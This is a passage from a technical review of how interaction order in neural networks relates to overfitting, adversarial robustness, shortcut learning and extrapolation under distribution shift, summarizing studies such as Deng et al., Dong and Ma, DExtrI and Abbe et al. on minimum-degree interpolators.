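Deng and colleagues changed the order of image networks by adding a term to the loss. They measure order as context order, the number of visible background inputs. To compute the term, they take the network's average output with a large part of the picture visible and subtract a rescaled average with a smaller part visible. This difference mainly reflects interactions that depend on a context of roughly the chosen size. The term penalizes confident predictions based on this difference alone.

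Penalizing interactions that need at least 70% of the picture produced low-order networks, and penalizing those that need at most half of it produced high-order networks. Measurements after training confirmed that the interactions had shifted as intended. The table gives the training loss and the gap between training and test loss for low-order, normal and high-order networks, in that order.

| Network and data | Training loss | Loss gap |
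|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.093 / 0.004 / 0.004 | 0.384 / 0.580 / 0.761 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.059 / 0.002 / 0.002 | 0.396 / 0.507 / 0.614 |
| AlexNet, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.188 / 0.016 / 0.027 | 1.66 / 2.76 / 2.88 |
| VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.226 / 0.006 / 0.011 | 1.75 / 2.98 / 3.35 |

The gap grows with order in every row. Deng and colleagues conclude that low-order networks generalize better but fit the training data less well, and that high-order networks do the opposite. The table is consistent with the conclusion about generalization but only partly with the one about fit, because the high-order image networks fitted the training data no better than the normal ones.

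A smaller gap does not necessarily mean a better model, since a network that learned nothing would have almost no gap. Adding the gap to the training loss gives the test loss, which for AlexNet on CIFAR-10 is about 0.48, 0.58 and 0.77. The low-order networks have the lowest test loss in all four rows, but loss depends on confidence as well as accuracy. If two networks misclassify the same pictures, the more confident one has the higher loss. The extra term penalizes confident predictions, so it could lower the test loss without making more predictions correct.

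The accuracy figures support this caution. In similar experiments on two tabular datasets, Census and Commercial, Deng and colleagues found that the final test accuracies of low-order, normal and high-order networks were close. A useful control would be a network trained to be less confident without changing its interaction order.

Low order also had a disadvantage. Deng and colleagues covered parts of the test pictures, either at random or only around the edges, which left the centre intact. The high-order networks did much better when only the edges were covered, which indicates that they used the overall shape of the object. The low-order networks did about as well, or better, when random parts were covered, so they seem to have relied on local details. Two networks with the same test accuracy could differ in this way.

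Quanshi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University is an author of this study and of all three studies in the section on two-phase learning. The four studies support one another, but they share much of their theory and the practice of masking inputs. If masking distorts the measured order, it could distort all four results in the same direction. Other groups, using other measures, also found in their work on double descent, dropout and SIAN that surplus high-order interactions often accompany overfitting.

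### Adversarial robustness

An adversarial attack alters an input slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. Demyanenko and colleagues studied a simpler form of robustness by flipping the signs of randomly chosen pixels in correctly classified digits until the network changed its answer. Among two-layer networks of different widths, the answer changed after the fewest flips at the width where the Boolean mean dimension peaked.

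The two measurements overlap by construction, because the Boolean mean dimension adds up the effects of flipping each input. A network with a high value is therefore sensitive to flips on random inputs by definition. The new finding is that this sensitivity carries over to real digits, which look nothing like random inputs. But random flips are much weaker than an attack that chooses the most damaging pixels.

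Deng and colleagues used such an attack on their tabular networks. The attack changes the inputs in many small steps, each in the direction that most increases the network's loss, while keeping the change to every input within a fixed limit. The table gives the percentage of answers that stayed correct. MLP-5 and MLP-8 are plain networks with five and eight layers.

| Trained to be | Census, MLP-5 | Census, MLP-8 | Commercial, MLP-5 | Commercial, MLP-8 |
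|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order | 42.40 | 44.65 | 29.76 | 28.86 |
| Normal | 38.22 | 39.33 | 27.01 | 25.92 |
| Middle-order | 15.93 | 18.10 | 23.70 | 22.55 |
| High-order | 7.31 | 2.02 | 22.00 | 20.58 |

Deng and colleagues intervened on order and ordinary accuracy hardly changed, so their result is the best evidence so far that order can affect a kind of failure that test accuracy does not reveal. On Census with MLP-5, pushing the network towards low order raised its accuracy under attack by about 4 percentage points, while pushing it towards high order lowered it by about 31. Most of this difference therefore comes from networks deliberately trained away from low-order interactions, and such networks may be rare in practice. On Commercial, the gain was about 3 points and the loss about 5.

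Cheng and colleagues altered images with a one-step attack and compared the interactions before and after. The interactions changed mostly at middle orders, as they did when the researchers added noise to the weights. But there are far more sets of middle size, so we would expect the same pattern if the attack disturbed every interaction by a similar amount. The result is therefore weak evidence that attacks exploit interactions of any particular order.

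An attack also differs from most distribution shifts because it makes many small changes chosen to make one particular network fail. A picture of a waterbird on land combines two familiar things, and nobody designed it to mislead. A low-order network that resists the attack could still misclassify the bird if the low-order rule it learned was to look for water.

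## Why high-order components can break under shift

The mathematical case for the brittleness hypothesis is that training data constrain high-order components less than low-order ones, and that a shift can magnify errors in high-order components more. Both claims depend on assumptions about the function the model is meant to learn, the kind of shift and the choice of inputs.

### One unseen cell

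As in the waterbirds example, an additive rule determines the value of an unseen combination, but a rule with an interaction does not. Suppose a laboratory tests two cancer drugs on cell cultures but never gives both together. Write f(1,0) for the share of cells that survive drug A alone, f(0,1) for drug B alone and f(0,0) for neither. If the effects add up, the missing value follows from the other three:

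f(1,1) = f(1,0) + f(0,1) − f(0,0)

If survival is 100% untreated, 80% under drug A and 70% under drug B, an additive model predicts 50% under both drugs together. An interaction term c·x₁x₂ would be zero in all three observed conditions, so the data cannot determine c.

Additivity helps more as the number of inputs grows. *Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation* (2026) points out that with d factors, on the order of d training conditions can be enough to reach about 2^d new combinations. Ten drugs, each given or not, make 1,024 combinations. The table gives the fewest measurements that determine all of them, starting with no drugs and adding single drugs, then pairs, then triples. It also gives the largest possible error in the prediction for all ten drugs together if each measurement may be off by one percentage point.

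| Highest order allowed | Measurements needed | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 19 points |
| 2 | 56 | 161 points |
| 3 | 176 | 799 points |

The errors build up because the prediction adds and subtracts the measurements, some of them many times. The last column gives the error if every measurement error pushes the prediction the same way. That is unlikely, and extra measurements would reduce the error. Still, a model with interactions needs more data and extrapolates less reliably, even when the data are enough in principle.

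### How errors grow with order

A shift can also do damage without creating new combinations, by making rare ones common. Suppose the inputs are independent both before and after the shift, and no value of any input becomes more than B times as likely. Let p be the old density, q the new one and g_u a component that depends on the k inputs in u. Then

E_q[g_u²] = ∫ g_u² Π q_i ≤ B^k ∫ g_u² Π p_i = B^k E_p[g_u²]

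where the products run over the inputs in u. With B = 2, the mean square can at most double at order one but can grow 32-fold at order five, because each of the five inputs can double how often it takes a harmful value.

This limit is a worst case, which a component reaches only if it is large exactly where all k densities grow by the full factor. Only inputs that shift count towards k, so if just one input shifts, the limit is B at every order. However, high-order components are more likely to contain a shifted input. If 10 of 100 inputs shift, they appear in 10% of the single-input components but 42% of the possible five-input components.

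The bound limits the model's error only if it is applied to the components of that error (the difference between the model and the target function), not the components of the model's output. A model that has correctly learned a fifth-order rule has no fifth-order error to magnify, however high its mean dimension. Mean dimension is a warning sign only if models with large high-order components also tend to have large high-order errors. The experiments with mislabelled examples give some reason to expect this, since the networks used high-order interactions to memorise wrong labels.

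The bound also treats each component separately. Functional ANOVA components are uncorrelated under the training distribution, so their mean squares add up to the total, but this can fail after a shift. For example, suppose there are five inputs, each +1 or -1, and the error is the sum of a constant and all 31 products of the inputs, each with a coefficient of 0.01. On random inputs, the mean square of the error is 0.0032. If every input is always +1 after the shift, the mean square of each component stays the same, but all 32 components are now positive and add up to an error of 0.32. The squared error is then 0.1024, 32 times the original mean square.

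### Guarantees for additive models

Real inputs are usually correlated, and a shift may change the correlations while each input keeps its own distribution. Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, study this case. They consider two models that nearly agree on the training distribution P and ask how much they can disagree on the shifted distribution Q:

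τ = the largest possible value of E_Q[(f − g)²] / E_P[(f − g)²]

Here f and g can be any two functions in the chosen class. If one is the true function, τ limits how much the other's error can grow.

For additive functions of two inputs with finitely many values, τ is finite under two conditions. Every value that occurs after the shift must also occur in training, and the training combinations must be connected. They are connected if drawing a dot for each value of each input, and a line between any two values that occur together in training, joins all the dots into one piece. The three drug cells meet this condition. A training set with only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water fails it because the dots form two pieces, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of the bird from that of the background.

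The bound is

τ ≤ (2 / λ₂) × (the largest factor by which any single value becomes more common)

where λ₂ is an eigenvalue that measures how well connected the combinations are and equals zero if they fall into separate pieces. If the three drug cells are equally common in training, λ₂ is 0.5. If every culture then receives both drugs, each drug goes from a third of the cultures to all of them, so the bound is 4 × 3 = 12. The true worst case is 9, because equal errors in the three observed cells can add up to an error three times as large in the fourth.

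Dong and Ma consider d continuous inputs and assume that each input keeps its distribution under shift and that every pair is jointly Gaussian. They prove that τ is at most d/λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the training correlation matrix. For two inputs with correlation r, this bound equals 2/(1 − |r|), which is 4 at a correlation of 0.5 and 40 at 0.95.

There is no such limit once interactions are allowed. Suppose the error is (x₁ − x₂)ⁿ and the correlation between two standard Gaussian inputs drops from 0.95 to zero. The mean squared error then grows by a factor of 20ⁿ. This is 20-fold for n = 1, where the error is additive, 400-fold for n = 2, where the error contains the product x₁x₂, and 8,000-fold for n = 3. For every n above 1, the error contains only pairwise interactions, so the guarantee already fails at order two.

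A third theorem allows any interactions inside each of two groups of inputs, but none between the groups. It assumes that all the inputs are jointly Gaussian, that each group keeps the same distribution under the shift, and that the inputs within a group are uncorrelated with equal variances. The limit is then 2/λ_min. High-order interactions are therefore harmless in this setting if they stay within a group whose distribution does not change. The proof does not extend to three or more groups.

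*Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) also studies sums of two functions, one of simple features and one of complex features. In the most favourable case, its error bound depends only on how much the distribution of the complex features shifts, so a spurious correlation between the two kinds of features does no harm.

Dong and Ma prove that when the shifted data include points away from the training data, an unrestricted two-layer network can be exactly zero on all the training data and arbitrarily large on the new points. Their proof constructs such a network by placing a bump where there are no training data, but ordinary training might never produce a network like this.

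They therefore also trained networks on simulated data, where the target was a sum of two functions, one for each group of inputs. One model had the same additive structure, and the other was a single network that could combine all the inputs. On familiar data, their losses were almost equal, at 0.00100 and 0.00105. After the shift, the additive model's loss was 0.00118 and the unrestricted network's was 0.01235. Ordinary test error did not reveal this tenfold difference. But the experiment favoured the additive model, because the target had exactly the structure built into that model.

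### Extrapolating with interactions

Additivity is not the only restriction that can determine an unseen cell. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, present DExtrI, a method that learns from data in which only one input at a time differs from zero and then predicts combinations. Its model is

Y = Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ g_k(β_k·x + h_k(ε))

The first sum is additive. The second applies each curve g_k to a weighted sum of inputs plus a function of random noise ε, which produces interactions when g_k is not a straight line.

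The noise provides the missing information because it enters before the curve is applied. Suppose the average outcome is 1 without treatment and 2 with either drug alone. These averages are consistent with a drug that adds 1 to every outcome or one that doubles every outcome. We can distinguish the two from the full distribution, because doubling stretches it and adding 1 only moves it. If both drugs double the outcome, the predicted average for the combination is 4, whereas an additive model fitted to the averages predicts 3.

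Šola and colleagues prove that single-input data can determine the whole function, but only under strict conditions. The interaction part must always increase with the noise. In the main theorem, the curves must be built from exponentials and polynomials but cannot be plain polynomials, and the noise must enter different interactions in sufficiently different ways. A noise-free term such as c·x₁x₂ is zero in all the single-input data, so these data cannot rule it out, and the theorem assumes that no such terms exist. The networks used in practice do not enforce all of these conditions.

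The experiments compared DExtrI with an additive network and an unrestricted one. For the two drug datasets, the models trained on single drugs and predicted combinations. For the other datasets in the table, they trained on examples in which at most one input was far from its usual value. The table gives mean squared errors on the test combinations. Where there were three training sets to choose from, it gives the results for the largest.

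| Dataset | Additive network | Unrestricted network | DExtrI |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neil drug combinations | 1.675 | 2.519 | 1.045 |
| ALMANAC drug combinations | 0.731 | 0.807 | 0.820 |
| Seoul bicycle hire | 0.52 | 1.13 | 0.44 |
| Power plant output | 4.37 | 4.93 | 0.52 |
| Airfoil noise | 11.4 | 2.51 | 1.35 |
| Gas turbine output | 4.08 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| California house prices | 2.73 | 2.36 | 1.23 |
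| Abalone age | 1.76 | 4.62 | 1.41 |

Under the brittleness hypothesis, the additive network should beat the unrestricted one on new combinations. It did on both drug collections and on seven of eight other tasks, which were to predict how a network's error depends on its training settings. But it lost 13 of 18 comparisons on the last six datasets in the table, each tested at three training sizes. Their training sets contained small joint changes in the inputs, so the unrestricted network may have learned some real interactions from them.

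DExtrI had the lowest error in all 18 of those comparisons and on seven of the eight training-settings tasks. Allowing interactions of a restricted form often worked better than forbidding them or leaving them unrestricted. But DExtrI was also trained with a different loss, so its structure may not explain all of the improvement. Its error on the O'Neil data was still large, at about one standard deviation of the training outcomes.

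In *Interaction Asymmetry*, Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024) propose another restriction, that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. The front half of a car cannot move without the back half, but the car can move without changing the street. In their theory, the function that turns a description of several concepts into a picture is a sum of one arbitrary function per concept, plus products of variables from different concepts up to a chosen degree. They call this degree the order, so x₁²x₂ has order three by their count, although it involves only two inputs.

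They prove that such a model can generalize to unseen combinations for degrees up to two. The model must already represent the concepts separately on the training data, and those data must fill a region instead of lying along separate lines. In the drug example, this means testing some small doses of both drugs together. If the interaction is c·x₁x₂, it contributes 0.01c at doses of 0.1 and 0.1, so measuring that contribution determines c and therefore the effect at full doses. But any error in the measurement grows a hundredfold at full doses. The experiments by Brady and colleagues tested whether a network learned to represent objects separately, not whether it handled new combinations.

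### Targets that contain interactions

The guarantees for additive models require a nearly additive target. Dong and Ma make this explicit in a bound on the mean squared error after the shift:

shifted error ≤ (8τ + 4)ε + 4τ × (training error)

Here ε is the error of the best additive model, averaged over the old and new distributions. If τ is 40 and ε is 0.01, the first term alone is 3.24. A small interaction in the target can therefore make the guarantee useless, and an additive rule that fits the training data perfectly can still be wrong on the unseen cell.

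Biology provides examples of both situations. *Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions* (2026) reports that conditional flow models, a type of generative model, predict nonexistent non-additive effects for unseen combinations. It also cites work in which deep models failed to beat simple additive or average predictions for the effects of two simultaneous perturbations. These results fit the brittleness hypothesis. But DExtrI's advantage over the additive network on the O'Neil data suggests that some drug interactions, which an additive model cannot predict, are large enough to matter.

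### New values of a single input

Low order gives no comparable protection when a single input leaves its old range. The factor B is then infinite, so the bound fails even at order one. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, explain that data alone do not determine a function outside the observed range, so any prediction there requires an extra assumption. The simplest version of their assumption is that the function's slope is never more extreme outside the range than inside it. If the slope was always between 1 and 3, then two units past the last observation the function must have risen by between 2 and 6, and these limits widen with distance.

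*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) combines a limit on slopes with a limit on interaction order. In its first-order model, the uncertainty depends on how far each input, taken separately, is from the values seen in training. A new combination of familiar values is therefore at distance zero, but a single unfamiliar value, such as a new temperature, is not.

Common models have built-in assumptions about how to extrapolate beyond the training range, which their users often did not choose. Decision trees predict a constant there. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* shows that ordinary ReLU networks quickly become linear in any direction away from the origin, so they extrapolate most curves badly. An additive model built from such networks has the same problem with each of its curves.

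*Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) offers a partial solution, which DExtrI later adapted for combinations. If random noise is added to an input before the curve is applied, some outcomes near the edge of the observed range contain information about the curve beyond it. A model of the full distribution of outcomes can use this information, provided the curve always rises or always falls. If the noise is added to the output instead, the outcomes contain no such information.

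### The choice of coordinates

Whether a shift brings a new combination or a new single value can depend on how the inputs are described. If the inputs are the sum and difference of the two drug doses, the observed cells have sums of 0, 1 and 1, and the missing cell has a sum of 2, which never occurred in training. A function that is additive in the sum and difference can therefore take any value at the missing cell, whereas the observed cells determine that value for a function that is additive in the original doses.

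Such a rotation of the inputs can also change the order of a fixed function, as it did for x₁² − x₂² in the earlier example with PCA features. The order depends on the output scale too. If survival is 80% with one drug and 70% with the other, and the effects multiply, the prediction for both drugs is 56% instead of the 50% obtained by adding the effects, and the function is additive only after taking logarithms. A low order is therefore evidence of reliable extrapolation only if the inputs and the output scale match how the effects combine.

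Some theories avoid part of this problem. Brady and colleagues require their condition to hold under every invertible linear change of coordinates within a concept. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) treats each perturbation as a shift in a learned internal space, where shifts add as vectors. Rotating the space preserves vector addition, so the model needs to learn the space only up to a rotation. It can then predict new combinations of the directions it has seen, but not a perturbation in a new direction.

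The inputs used to measure order may also differ from the parts that a network combines internally. A network could recognise the bird from hundreds of interacting pixels, recognise the background in the same way and then add the two results. Its mean dimension over pixels could be high, but it could still score a waterbird on land correctly if the true score is also a sum of a bird part and a background part.

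## Why a low-order model can be the one that fails

If the true rule contains an interaction that the training data do not reveal, a learner that favours low order can fit those data perfectly with the wrong rule. This is the mathematical argument for the shortcut hypothesis. But a wrong rule that fits the training data can also have the same order as the true rule or a higher one.

### Three ambiguous training sets

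Suppose every input is +1 or −1 and the model makes no errors in training. Each row of the table gives a condition on the training data under which a wrong rule agrees with the target on every example.

| Target | Condition in training | Wrong rule | Order of the wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | x₂ is always +1 | x₁ | Lower (1 instead of 2) |
| x₁ | x₂ always equals x₁ | x₂ | Equal (1) |
| x₁ | x₂x₃ always equals x₁ | x₂x₃ | Higher (2 instead of 1) |

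If the inputs later become independent, each wrong rule is right only half the time, no better than chance. When order is measured on independent inputs, only the failing model has order 1 in the first row, both models do in the second, and only the sound model does in the third. Order alone therefore can't identify the wrong rule.

In the third row, the same labelled examples would make x₁ the shortcut if the designer had intended x₂x₃. A learner that favours low order returns x₁ either way, and only someone who knows the task can tell whether that is correct. The same ambiguity arises for agents when more than one goal fits their training rewards.

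### The minimum-degree interpolator

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines which rule a network learns in such cases. The network trains on every combination of inputs in one part of the domain and is tested only on combinations from the rest. It fits the training part exactly, so its performance on the unseen part depends on which of the many perfectly fitting functions it learns.

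Several kinds of model learn the minimum-degree interpolator. Any function that fits the training data can be written in Fourier-Walsh form, as a weighted sum of products of inputs. The degree of a product is the number of inputs in it, which equals the interaction order when each input is plus or minus one. The minimum-degree interpolator is the fitting function with the smallest sum of squared weights at the highest degree, with ties broken by the sum at the next degree down, and so on. It is unique, because if two different functions tied at every degree, their average would also fit the data and would have less weight.

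The minimum-degree interpolator is x₁ in both the first and third rows of the table, but x₁ is correct only in the third. In the second row the interpolator is (x₁ + x₂)/2, because two squared weights of ¼ add up to less than one squared weight of 1. When the two inputs disagree, this function outputs zero, which does not indicate either answer.

Abbe and colleagues also consider a majority vote among three people, where the first two never both vote −1 in training. The majority function is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2, and the minimum-degree interpolator is

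(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2

The two functions agree on all six combinations in the training data. But if the first two people vote −1 and the third votes +1, the interpolator outputs +1, which is the minority's vote. The interpolator's mean dimension is 1.25, compared with 1.5 for the true majority function.

Low-order rules can also extrapolate to extreme values. If the target is x₁x₂ and only the case where both inputs equal −1 is missing, the interpolator is x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is the additive prediction from the drug example. In the missing case it gives −3, but the product is +1. For a product of three inputs with only the all-negative case missing, the interpolator gives 7 there, but the product is −1.

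### Which models learn it

Abbe and colleagues prove that a random feature model approaches the minimum-degree interpolator when it has very many features and inputs. The proof requires that the target depend on only a few of the inputs and that the activation function satisfy a technical condition.

The proof relies on the size of the weights. In a typical random feature of d inputs, any given product of k inputs has a squared coefficient of roughly 1/dᵏ. To output that product at full strength, the model needs trainable weights whose squares add up to roughly dᵏ. With 15 inputs, that sum is on the order of 15 for a single input, 225 for a pair and 3,375 for a triple. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the solution that fits the data with the smallest weights, so it uses a lower-order product whenever one fits equally well.

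The common ReLU activation only partly meets the condition. In one experiment, a product of three inputs fit the data as well as the same product multiplied by a fourth input, which was fixed at +1. A random feature model with ReLU gave the two products equal weight, while one with a polynomial activation used only the three-input product.

Abbe and colleagues also prove versions of the result for two kinds of linear network with small initial weights. Because these networks have no interactions, the proofs only concern how weight is divided between the constant and an input fixed at +1, and they show that the input receives almost none.

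For other networks, the evidence is experimental. A Transformer in which every position could use information from every other position learned a solution very close to the minimum-degree interpolator on three functions of 15 inputs. An ordinary network with four hidden layers learned a mixture that kept part of the higher-order term, and high learning rates could increase that part.

One set of experiments matches the first row of the table. The target was a product of two among 16 inputs, and one of the two was fixed at +1 in training. If x₂ is the fixed input, the functions of these two inputs that fit the data have the form

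(1 − α)x₁ + αx₁x₂

where α, the leakage, is 0 for the shortcut and 1 for the target. Abbe and colleagues trained Transformers with causal attention, in which each position uses only itself and earlier positions. Without explicit information about position, the leakage was 0.55 and 0.47 for two placements of the inputs and at most 0.15 for the other six. With position information it never exceeded 0.17. A leakage of 0.55 gives −0.1x₁ when x₂ becomes −1, which has the correct sign but is far too small.

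Irrelevant inputs can also affect which rule a model learns. When the target was a product of four inputs and there were no other inputs, a Transformer almost recovered it even though one of the four was fixed in training. With a few extra inputs that had no effect on the target, the Transformer learned the lower-order rule instead.

The higher-order rule may also be the more regular one. In another experiment, the target was the sum of 15 products, each of three neighbouring inputs on a ring, and the training data left out every example in which one particular triple was all negative. The Transformer replaced that triple's product with its lower-order substitute. The substitute is off by 8 on one eighth of all inputs, which gives a mean squared error of 8, and the measured error was 8.14. When training also penalized changes in the output when the inputs were reordered, the Transformer recovered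 most of the missing product and the error fell to 0.95.

### Longer inputs than in training

Networks often fail on longer versions of a problem they have learned, such as adding numbers with more digits. Abbe and colleagues model this with a product of k inputs, where no training example contains more than r inputs equal to −1. An input of +1 leaves the product unchanged, so the number of −1s represents length.

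Exactly one function of order r or lower fits these examples, and if r is less than k it is not the product. Its mean squared error over all inputs is larger than

C(k − 1, r)²

where C(k − 1, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from k − 1. For a product of ten inputs trained on up to five −1s, the bound is 126², or 15,876. A model that always answered zero would have an error of 1. In an experiment with 15 inputs, networks trained on shorter examples learned less of the full product and more low-order terms.

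The same bias can help if training starts with short examples and gradually adds longer ones. A network trained this way learned the product of 30 inputs, but the same network failed without this schedule, even with 100,000 examples.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* that no learning method can solve the general problem, because short examples contain no information about what the additional positions contribute. All rules that fit the short examples do equally well on the long ones when their performance is averaged over every possible target that agrees with the short examples.

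The network's design can supply the missing information. Chen and colleagues compare two ways of representing position in a simplified attention model. If each position has its own representation, the weights between unseen positions end up at zero. If the weights depend only on the distance between positions, a weight learned on short inputs also applies to long ones. Both versions converge to a minimum-degree interpolator, but they build their functions from different components, so a function that is simple for one design may be complex or unavailable for another.

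A few long examples may also be enough to keep a model from learning the simplest wrong rule. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which including a tiny fraction of long sequences in training greatly improved performance on other long sequences. They suggest that a model trained only on three-digit addition may learn to ignore later digits, and that a few five-digit sums prevent this.

### Inputs with more than two values

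Many real inputs, such as temperatures and pixel values, have more than two possible values. If an input x can only be 1 or −1, x² is always 1, so there is no separate x² term. When x can take more values, a function of x alone can have any degree, so degree and interaction order are no longer the same.

Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, trained a Transformer on x₁x₂ with inputs of −1, 0 or 1. At least one of x₁ and x₂ was always 1 in training, so the rule x₁ + x₂ − 1 fitted perfectly and had degree one. The Transformer instead approached a function of degree four:

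½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² − x₂² + x₁x₂ + x₁²x₂²)

For inputs of −1, 0 and 1, this function equals the smaller of the two inputs. It involves only two inputs, so its interaction order is at most two. If all values are equally likely and the inputs are independent, its mean dimension is 1.26, compared with 2 for the true product and 1 for the additive rule. The Transformer's rule therefore had a lower mean dimension than the true product, but it was still wrong on most unseen combinations.

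Random feature models gave mixed results. When the target was the constant 1 and x₁ was fixed at 1, a model with one polynomial activation learned about 0.6 + 0.4x₁. When the target was x₁x₂, models with four standard activations came close to x₁ + x₂ − 1. Pushkin and colleagues prove that the minimum-degree bias returns if the random weights are very small and the activation is a suitable polynomial. In general, though, the minimum-degree interpolator is not a reliable prediction for inputs with many values.

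### Other kinds of simplicity

Most research on "simplicity bias" defines simplicity by something other than interaction order, such as linearity, a short description, or low frequency (the output changes slowly as an input changes). The table lists rules whose simplicity depends on the definition used.

| Rule | Order | Other properties |
|---|---|---|
| sin(50x₁) | 1 | Short description, high frequency |
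| Sum of 1,000 inputs with arbitrary weights | 1 | Linear, long description |
| Smaller of two inputs | At most 2 | Short description, not linear |
| Product of 15 inputs of ±1 | 15 | Short description, not linear |

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Harshay Shah and colleagues warned about simplicity bias. Abbe and colleagues summarize the result as showing that networks may rely only on simple features and ignore complex ones that also predict the label, and so may be vulnerable to adversarial changes and perform poorly when the data shift.

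In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where the bias hurts. They measured complexity as total variation, which is how much the output moves up and down along a straight line between two training examples. They then trained the activation function to improve results on held-out data and compared the learned function with ReLU, which tends to produce simple functions.

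The learned activations helped little on image classification, and those that started from ReLU ended up close to a standard smooth variant of it. The learned activations helped more when the network had to predict a digit's value as a number instead of choosing a category, and they also helped on tabular data and arithmetic tasks.

A test of shortcuts used pictures that combined a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, both of which predicted the label in training. When only the photograph was informative, the ReLU network scored about 10%, which is chance. Changing the activation function could make the network rely more on either the digit or the photograph. However, the researchers tuned each activation on validation data in which only the chosen feature predicted the label, so they needed to know which feature to favour. With enough further training, the network still came to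 rely mainly on the digit.

The improvements on other tasks don't show that higher order helps. On tabular data, the best method applied a separate learned curve to each input before passing it to an ordinary network. The curves produced sharp steps along single inputs, and such a step has high total variation but only order one. In one arithmetic task, the network added two numbers and gave the remainder after division by 27. If the numbers are independent and all values are equally likely, neither number alone gives any information about the answer, so each answer category is a pure interaction of order two. The network with the learned activation reached the solution about ten times faster than the ReLU network, but the target's order was the same for both.

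The best level of complexity also differed among the 16 tabular datasets. Simple functions were the most accurate on some of them, where ReLU did well, while more complex functions were the most accurate on others.

### How the amount of data changes the rule

In Marty and colleagues' compression account, the learner picks the rule with the lowest total cost,

L + N × b

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples and b is the average number of bits needed to encode a label using the rule.

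Suppose a colour rule takes 100 bits plus 0.5 bits per example, a shape rule takes 1,000 plus 0.2, and a watermark rule takes 10,000 plus 0.1. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest total bits will use colour below 3,000 examples, shape between 3,000 and 90,000, and watermark above 90,000. If only shape remains reliable after a shift, the learner is robust only in the middle range.

To estimate L for a neural network, Marty and colleagues train it on increasing amounts of data and add up its extra prediction loss until it has fully learned the rule.

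The researchers then changed the features and checked whether the switches moved as predicted. When colour was a less reliable cue, the networks switched to digit shape with fewer examples. When there were more watermark patterns to memorize, the networks needed more examples to switch from shape to watermarks. The real switches were gradual, whereas the theory predicts sudden ones because it covers only rules that use one kind of feature at a time.

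These experiments may contain both the failure the brittleness hypothesis describes and the one the shortcut hypothesis describes. Colour can be a low-order cue, because a network can add up the brightness of the red pixels and subtract that of the green ones. Recognizing a particular watermark probably requires several pixels together. If so, too little data led to a low-order shortcut and too much data led to a high-order one. Marty and colleagues didn't measure interaction order, so this is a guess.

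### How the optimizer changes the rule

When two rules have the same order, as in the second row of the table of ambiguous training sets, their relative strength can decide which one a network learns. Suppose a linear model receives x₁ and a stronger copy of it, sx₂, where x₂ equals x₁ throughout training. Gradient descent from zero learns

(x₁ + s²x₂) / (1 + s²)

With s = 3, x₂ accounts for 90% of the output, so the model follows x₂ whenever the inputs disagree.

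The outcome also depends on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) compare stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Muon, a newer and often faster optimizer. In simple linear networks, SGD learns strong patterns before weak ones. Muon makes each weight update roughly equal in size along its separate directions, so the network learns strong and weak patterns at the same rate.

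Dragutinović and colleagues trained networks on pictures of handwritten digits, each with one added bright pixel whose location revealed the correct answer, and then tested them on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was weak, the network trained with SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than the one trained with Muon, because the digit's shape was the stronger pattern and SGD learned it first. When the pixel was strong, the ranking reversed, because SGD concentrated on the pixel while Muon learned both features together.

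The pixel shortcut has order one at every brightness, because each category's score can depend on a single pixel. Its order therefore cannot explain why the ranking reversed. A simple classifier trained on the networks' last hidden layer could perfectly recover either feature, the digit or the pixel's location, even when the two conflicted. The optimizers changed how much the networks' answers depended on each feature.

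The comparison uses each network's best score on digits without the pixel, and knowing when to stop training to get that score requires data from after the shift. The pixel was also a perfect cue in the main experiment. When only 90% or 95% of the training pictures had it, both optimizers reached almost perfect peak accuracy on digits alone. But when the pixel pointed to the wrong answer, SGD still did better than the other optimizer with weak pixels and worse with strong ones.

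In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues trained linear networks to translate four numbers between seven input formats and seven output formats. Training covered 14 of the 49 pairs of formats. The network trained with SGD learned a shared mapping that worked for all 49, while the one trained with a simplified version of Muon memorized the training pairs and failed on most of the others. Both networks had interaction order one for any given pair of formats, because their outputs were linear. They differed in rank, the number of independent directions in a weight matrix. The shared layer's rank was about four in the SGD network, which was what the task needed, and considerably higher in the Muon network.

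## Tests on shifted data and rival predictors

In theory, a model that fails under distribution shift can have a higher or a lower interaction order than one that keeps working. Only experiments can show which case is more common. The ideal experiment would change only a model's interaction order and then measure its accuracy on shifted data. The available experiments either control order but measure something other than accuracy, or measure accuracy but control a related property, such as sensitivity to noise.

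### Noticing foreign inputs

In *A Unified Interpretation of Training-Time Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cheng, Jiang and Li (2025) controlled the interaction order of image classifiers and then measured out-of-distribution detection, the task of deciding whether an input comes from the same source as the training data. A detector calculates a score from the network's output and rejects any input that scores below a threshold.

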